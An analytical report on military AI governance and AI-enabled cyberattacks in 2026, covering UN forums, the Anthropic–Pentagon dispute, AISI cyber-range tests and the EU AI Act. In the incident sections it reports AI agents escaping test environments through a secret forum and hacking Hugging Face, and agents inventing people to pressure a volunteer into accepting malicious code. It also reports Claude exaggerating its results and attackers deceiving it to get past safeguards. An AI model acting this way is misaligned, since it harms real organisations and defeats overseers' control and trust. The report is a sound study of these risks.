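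The United States is meanwhile expanding its autonomous forces. In June, Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts and should begin operating by October 2027. A binding rule agreed in 2028 would therefore have to change forces that already exist.

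### The General Assembly, the summits and UNIDIR

No single state can block a text in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Fewer states support stronger commitments. The campaign counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. By September, only 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 members of the Geneva convention. That was up from 42 states a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

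These states could negotiate a treaty without the great powers, through the Assembly or on their own, as others did with landmines. Løvold thinks they now have to. They could write strict rules quickly, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Members might also leave under pressure, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

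The Assembly also has a broader track on military AI, which covers decision support as well as weapons. This scope matters because even if the Geneva talks fully succeed, they could leave a system like Lavender unregulated, since a human approves each of its targets. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, described that summer's UN discussions as a new forum on military AI.

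Decision support has also been on the agenda of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission that advised the summits recommended that humans be responsible at every stage from design to use, and that AI never be allowed to authorise a nuclear strike. Over 60 countries backed the 2023 text, but Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the new declaration.

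The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. They want responsible limits, but not ones that a less careful enemy could exploit. The dilemma applies to giving up a faster drone, since an army that does so may lose battles. It applies less to testing whether reviewers catch mistakes, because that wastes fewer missiles whatever the enemy does. Niël Henk Conradie, who wrote the Centre for European Policy's study with Küsters, similarly argues that avoiding targeting errors is an operational advantage as well as a moral duty.

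The newest body is a forum on military AI, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva opened in October 2026 for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He gave more detail about the institute's other projects, which include voluntary guidelines for companies and work on misuse of AI by armed groups.

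All five major nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, have helped fund the centre that runs the forum. This unusual support gives the forum a chance to bring together people who can't agree on a treaty. It may also be a sign that none of the five expects the forum to restrict them.

### A supplier sets limits

Companies that supply armies can also refuse certain uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

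In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, that the law already limited both, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

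On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

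Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, and an army can't ask its software supplier for permission during a battle. But manufacturers routinely state what their products can't safely do, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that kind of statement. Its objection to surveillance was more political, since it concerned what a government should be allowed to do even with a model that works perfectly. The Pentagon's response is harder to defend, because it could have bought from another supplier.

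Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but that it had accepted the "lawful use" language. One supplier's refusal therefore gave the Pentagon a reason to switch suppliers, and that pressure makes companies reluctant to hold out alone.

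Anthropic's limits also covered less than many people assumed. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and American forces used the company's chatbot to help identify targets. This use did not breach either exception, because people still approved the strikes. The company had refused to let its model choose targets on its own, but the model could still suggest hundreds of targets in a day to officers who might have little time to check them.

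## AI in cyberattack and defence: tests, incidents and rules

An AI agent can attack a computer network from a rented server in almost any country, whereas AI can help an army carry out a physical strike only if the army has weapons such as drones or missiles. Criminals can run such an agent as easily as soldiers can. Evidence about these agents comes from tests on simulated networks and reports of agents attacking real ones.

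### How a cyber range measures skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a series of results through 2026. In its simpler tests, a model attempts one task at a time, such as finding hidden data in a flawed system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and estimated their times for the rest. It then used these times to calculate the length of task each model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

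In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. By then the test could barely measure further progress, because only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

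A real intrusion takes many steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Over that many steps, a small difference in reliability has a large effect. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, an agent that succeeded at 96% of steps would finish 27% of its runs, while one that succeeded at 98% would finish 52%.

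AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of complete runs, so a government that tests a model only at launch can miss a large change. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI believes such gains weren't limited to one family of models.

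| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
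| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The early ranges were easy targets, and AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended system. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it without human help.

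*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that contrasting those five hours with the five months spent building the test, as some coverage did, compares passing a test with writing one. AISI has not said how long human attackers would need.

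### What the December result leaves open

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies when it sells the models, because it wanted to know what the models can do rather than what they will agree to do. OpenAI's own tests give some idea of the difference. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. The actual chance should be lower, because OpenAI watches accounts it considers risky and is stricter with them.

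Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team to read the alerts and throw the intruder out. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a team might have had time to stop the agent during the 15 hours. If the team had noticed the agent after two hours, it could have disconnected the machines the agent was using, but reading the alerts the next morning would have been too late.

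A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a company's network than of their ability to break into it. AISI plans to test the two separately.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked the latest updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Some of these limits made the attack easier. The lack of users may have made it harder, because there was nobody to trick.

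All twelve runs succeeded, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about one time in twenty. More importantly, all twelve were on the same network, and every run might have failed on a different one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, partly fills this gap by reporting results on 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, far more than the 34 solved by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed at most of them.

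A low success rate may not matter much to an attacker who pays $168 per attempt. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and if 2% succeeded, the attacker would have broken into 20 organisations for $8,400 each, far less than many criminals demand in ransom. The Zero Energy result can't show whether the success rate against defended networks is zero, 2% or 50%, and the difference between zero and 2% matters most.

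### Attacks with and without orders

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of deliberate AI use in cyberattacks. It said that a group it believed with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work, and succeeded in a small number of cases before Anthropic banned their accounts. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

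Only Anthropic could see the full record, and security researchers complained that it had published no technical details they could check. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes exaggerated, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The disclosure is good evidence that spies were using AI agents for real operations in 2025, but weaker evidence of exactly how much of the work the agents did or who sponsored the spies.

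In the 2026 incidents, nobody had ordered an attack on the victims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reported that the company's agents communicated through a secret forum throughout May and June and eventually broke out of their test environment onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the system. Two days later the agents escaped again, undetected. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems in tests that summer.

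OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that if the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold for Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did rate GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as Critical. Outsiders can check little of a rating that depends on the company's own interpretation of events.

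AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in the institute's own tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in late July, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that several cases came close.

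AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped, and it had switched off the companies' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so these figures are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear.

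Banning accounts and refusing requests can stop some spies, but would not have prevented the test incidents, because the user was the laboratory or the institute itself. Such tests need closed networks and someone watching while they run. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October after introducing such controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

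### The Commission's first test case

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

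Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's network was real. But the Act defines such testing as deliberate, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a simulation.

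A better argument for the Commission is that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. If that duty did not cover models still inside the laboratory, the word "development" would add very little. OpenAI could still point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duty had by then applied for almost a year.

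If the companies win, the EU's rules will cover a model that helps a customer break into a network, but not an unreleased model that breaks into one by itself. Lawmakers will have to amend the Act to cover the second case.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until the owner repairs it, so a model that finds flaws could help attackers or defenders. Software makers have used AI to repair flaws in unusually large numbers. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Volunteers and companies patched more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers.

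Defenders can also use AI to prove that software lacks certain flaws. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work; those for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

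A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For example, a program proven not to crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size may still crash on larger inputs or contain other kinds of mistake. A proof also can't protect a company whose employee has leaked a password. In most of that summer's test incidents, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

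The larger problem is that repairs reach users slowly, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw is. Suppose a company with a million customers publishes a repair, and each week half of those who still need it install it. If attackers take four weeks to exploit the flaw, 62,500 customers are still exposed by then. If AI cuts that time to one week, 500,000 are still exposed. Hospitals are likely to be among the last to install repairs, since they can't easily switch off a scanner to update it.

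*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more for a related reason. Chismon started from a saying by the researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an agent try anything and loses little if an attempt fails. A defender who lets an agent change a live network may cut off payroll or a hospital ward's computers, so managers want to approve each change first.

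The evidence so far is inconclusive. In September and again in early November, British officials saw no rise in attacks to match the surge in repairs. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements can be reconciled. The attackers in the later report were exploiting long-known weaknesses faster and more cheaply, so the newly found flaws may have contributed little. Organisations may also have become better at noticing when an attacker uses AI.

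Large software makers have probably gained more from AI than their attackers have, because they can search their own code and fix it immediately. Small organisations with old systems are probably worse off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised everyone to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. This is sound advice for a bank, but a village clinic with one part-time technician can't follow it without help.

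### Who gets the strongest models

Companies have tried to help defenders by giving them the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen organisations and committed over $100 million to securing critical software. By June, 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Meanwhile, some people on the chat service Discord had gained access without permission. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. The public version repairs flaws but refuses to write attacks, while vetted security firms and government testers can use a more permissive version.

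Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This could mean that the danger was small, or equally that one company's restriction protects people only until a competitor releases a similar model, which in this case took weeks.

Restricted release also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender. In May 2026, while access to Mythos Preview was still narrow, the European Parliament debated Europe's dependence on foreign models. The worry is that if an American company chooses which banks and power stations can use the best model to search their systems for flaws, the others have to wait while attackers catch up, and a change of policy in Washington could cut off even those it chose. The AI Act doesn't help, because the Commission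 can use it to keep a model off the European market but not to make a company offer one.

Building its own model would take Europe years, and negotiating guaranteed access would depend on American goodwill. Its other option is to rely on models that anyone can download. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because safeguards on American models hindered its analysis of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards that block victims as well as attackers can therefore lead victims to use foreign suppliers.

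### A hospital and eleven norms

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under three of the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, or harm the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the relevant information about an incident, exchange information on crime and terrorism, respect human rights, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, secure supply chains, and report software flaws responsibly.

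These norms predate AI agents by about a decade. A UN working group open to every member state discussed them until July 2025, when it agreed to hand over to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum meets every year, decides by consensus, and has separate groups for specific threats and for helping poorer states.

Suppose an AI agent running on rented servers in Chile disables the computers of a hospital in Portugal, and surgeons have to cancel operations for a week. The person who started the agent is in neither country and could be a spy, a criminal or a researcher whose test went wrong. The traces in the hospital's computers might look the same in all three cases.

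| Norm | What it asks here | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Don't damage critical infrastructure | No state should have ordered or knowingly supported the attack | It doesn't cover a criminal or a careless laboratory |
| Don't knowingly allow wrongful acts from your territory | Chile should act once it knows | Chile knew nothing, and the agent may have moved to another country |
| Answer requests for help | Chile should respond when Portugal asks | There is no deadline |
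| Weigh all the evidence | Portugal should not accuse anyone hastily | The server company and the model's developer hold the evidence abroad |

Attribution is the first step to fail. Portuguese investigators need the rental records from Chile and the agent's conversation logs from the developer, which may be in a third country. Even with both, they may trace the attack only to a stolen credit card. Anthropic was able to link the 2025 campaign to a group because it ran the model and could see the accounts. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had that information.

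A state can escape responsibility even if investigators identify it. Under international law, a state generally answers for private hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. An intelligence service might instead admit that it ran the agent itself, but say that it had told the agent only to copy files from a drug company and that the agent disabled the hospital on the way. The service could then deny that it meant to damage a hospital. The AISI incident makes such an excuse more believable than it would have been a few years ago, even when the government is lying.

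States could fix part of this without solving attribution. They could agree that whoever runs an agent is responsible for what it does, whatever its instructions were, just as national law often holds owners responsible for dangerous animals. They could also set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for preserving records and disconnecting servers that are attacking a hospital. Chile would have to act whether or not it was to blame, so Portugal wouldn't have to prove who was. The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents could do something similar for those two countries, if they ever settle its details. But in a forum that works by consensus, any state that benefits from ambiguity can block all of this.

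### Checking rules about software

Inspectors can count missiles because they are large and take months to build. Counting copies of an attack program is useless because its owner can make a thousand more in a minute. A state also can't safely show the program to an inspector because, unlike a missile, it becomes useless once a rival learns which flaw it exploits and repairs that flaw. The agent that attacks a hospital may also be the one the hospital's security company uses to test its defences, so finding that agent on a government's computers would not prove that the government intended an attack.

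A ban on owning such software is therefore nearly unenforceable. Rules about conduct are easier to check, at least afterwards. Anyone can see whether a country answered a request within 24 hours. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory's test networks are closed to the internet and that someone is watching the agents. AISI adopted both controls after its own incident.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what even these rules can do. The developer can't recall the copies, see what people do with them or cut off an abuser, and a skilled user can often train the safeguards away. The NCSC named cheap, capable open models as one reason for the autumn's rise in attacks. Leaving attack material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, is harder to undo than adding safeguards, but other developers would have to do it too. Open models also let a small country defend itself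 without anyone's permission, so many governments would oppose a ban on them. Inspections of the leading laboratories would still be worthwhile, because new abilities mostly appear there first, and defenders could use the months before open models catch up to fix the flaws that the new models can find.
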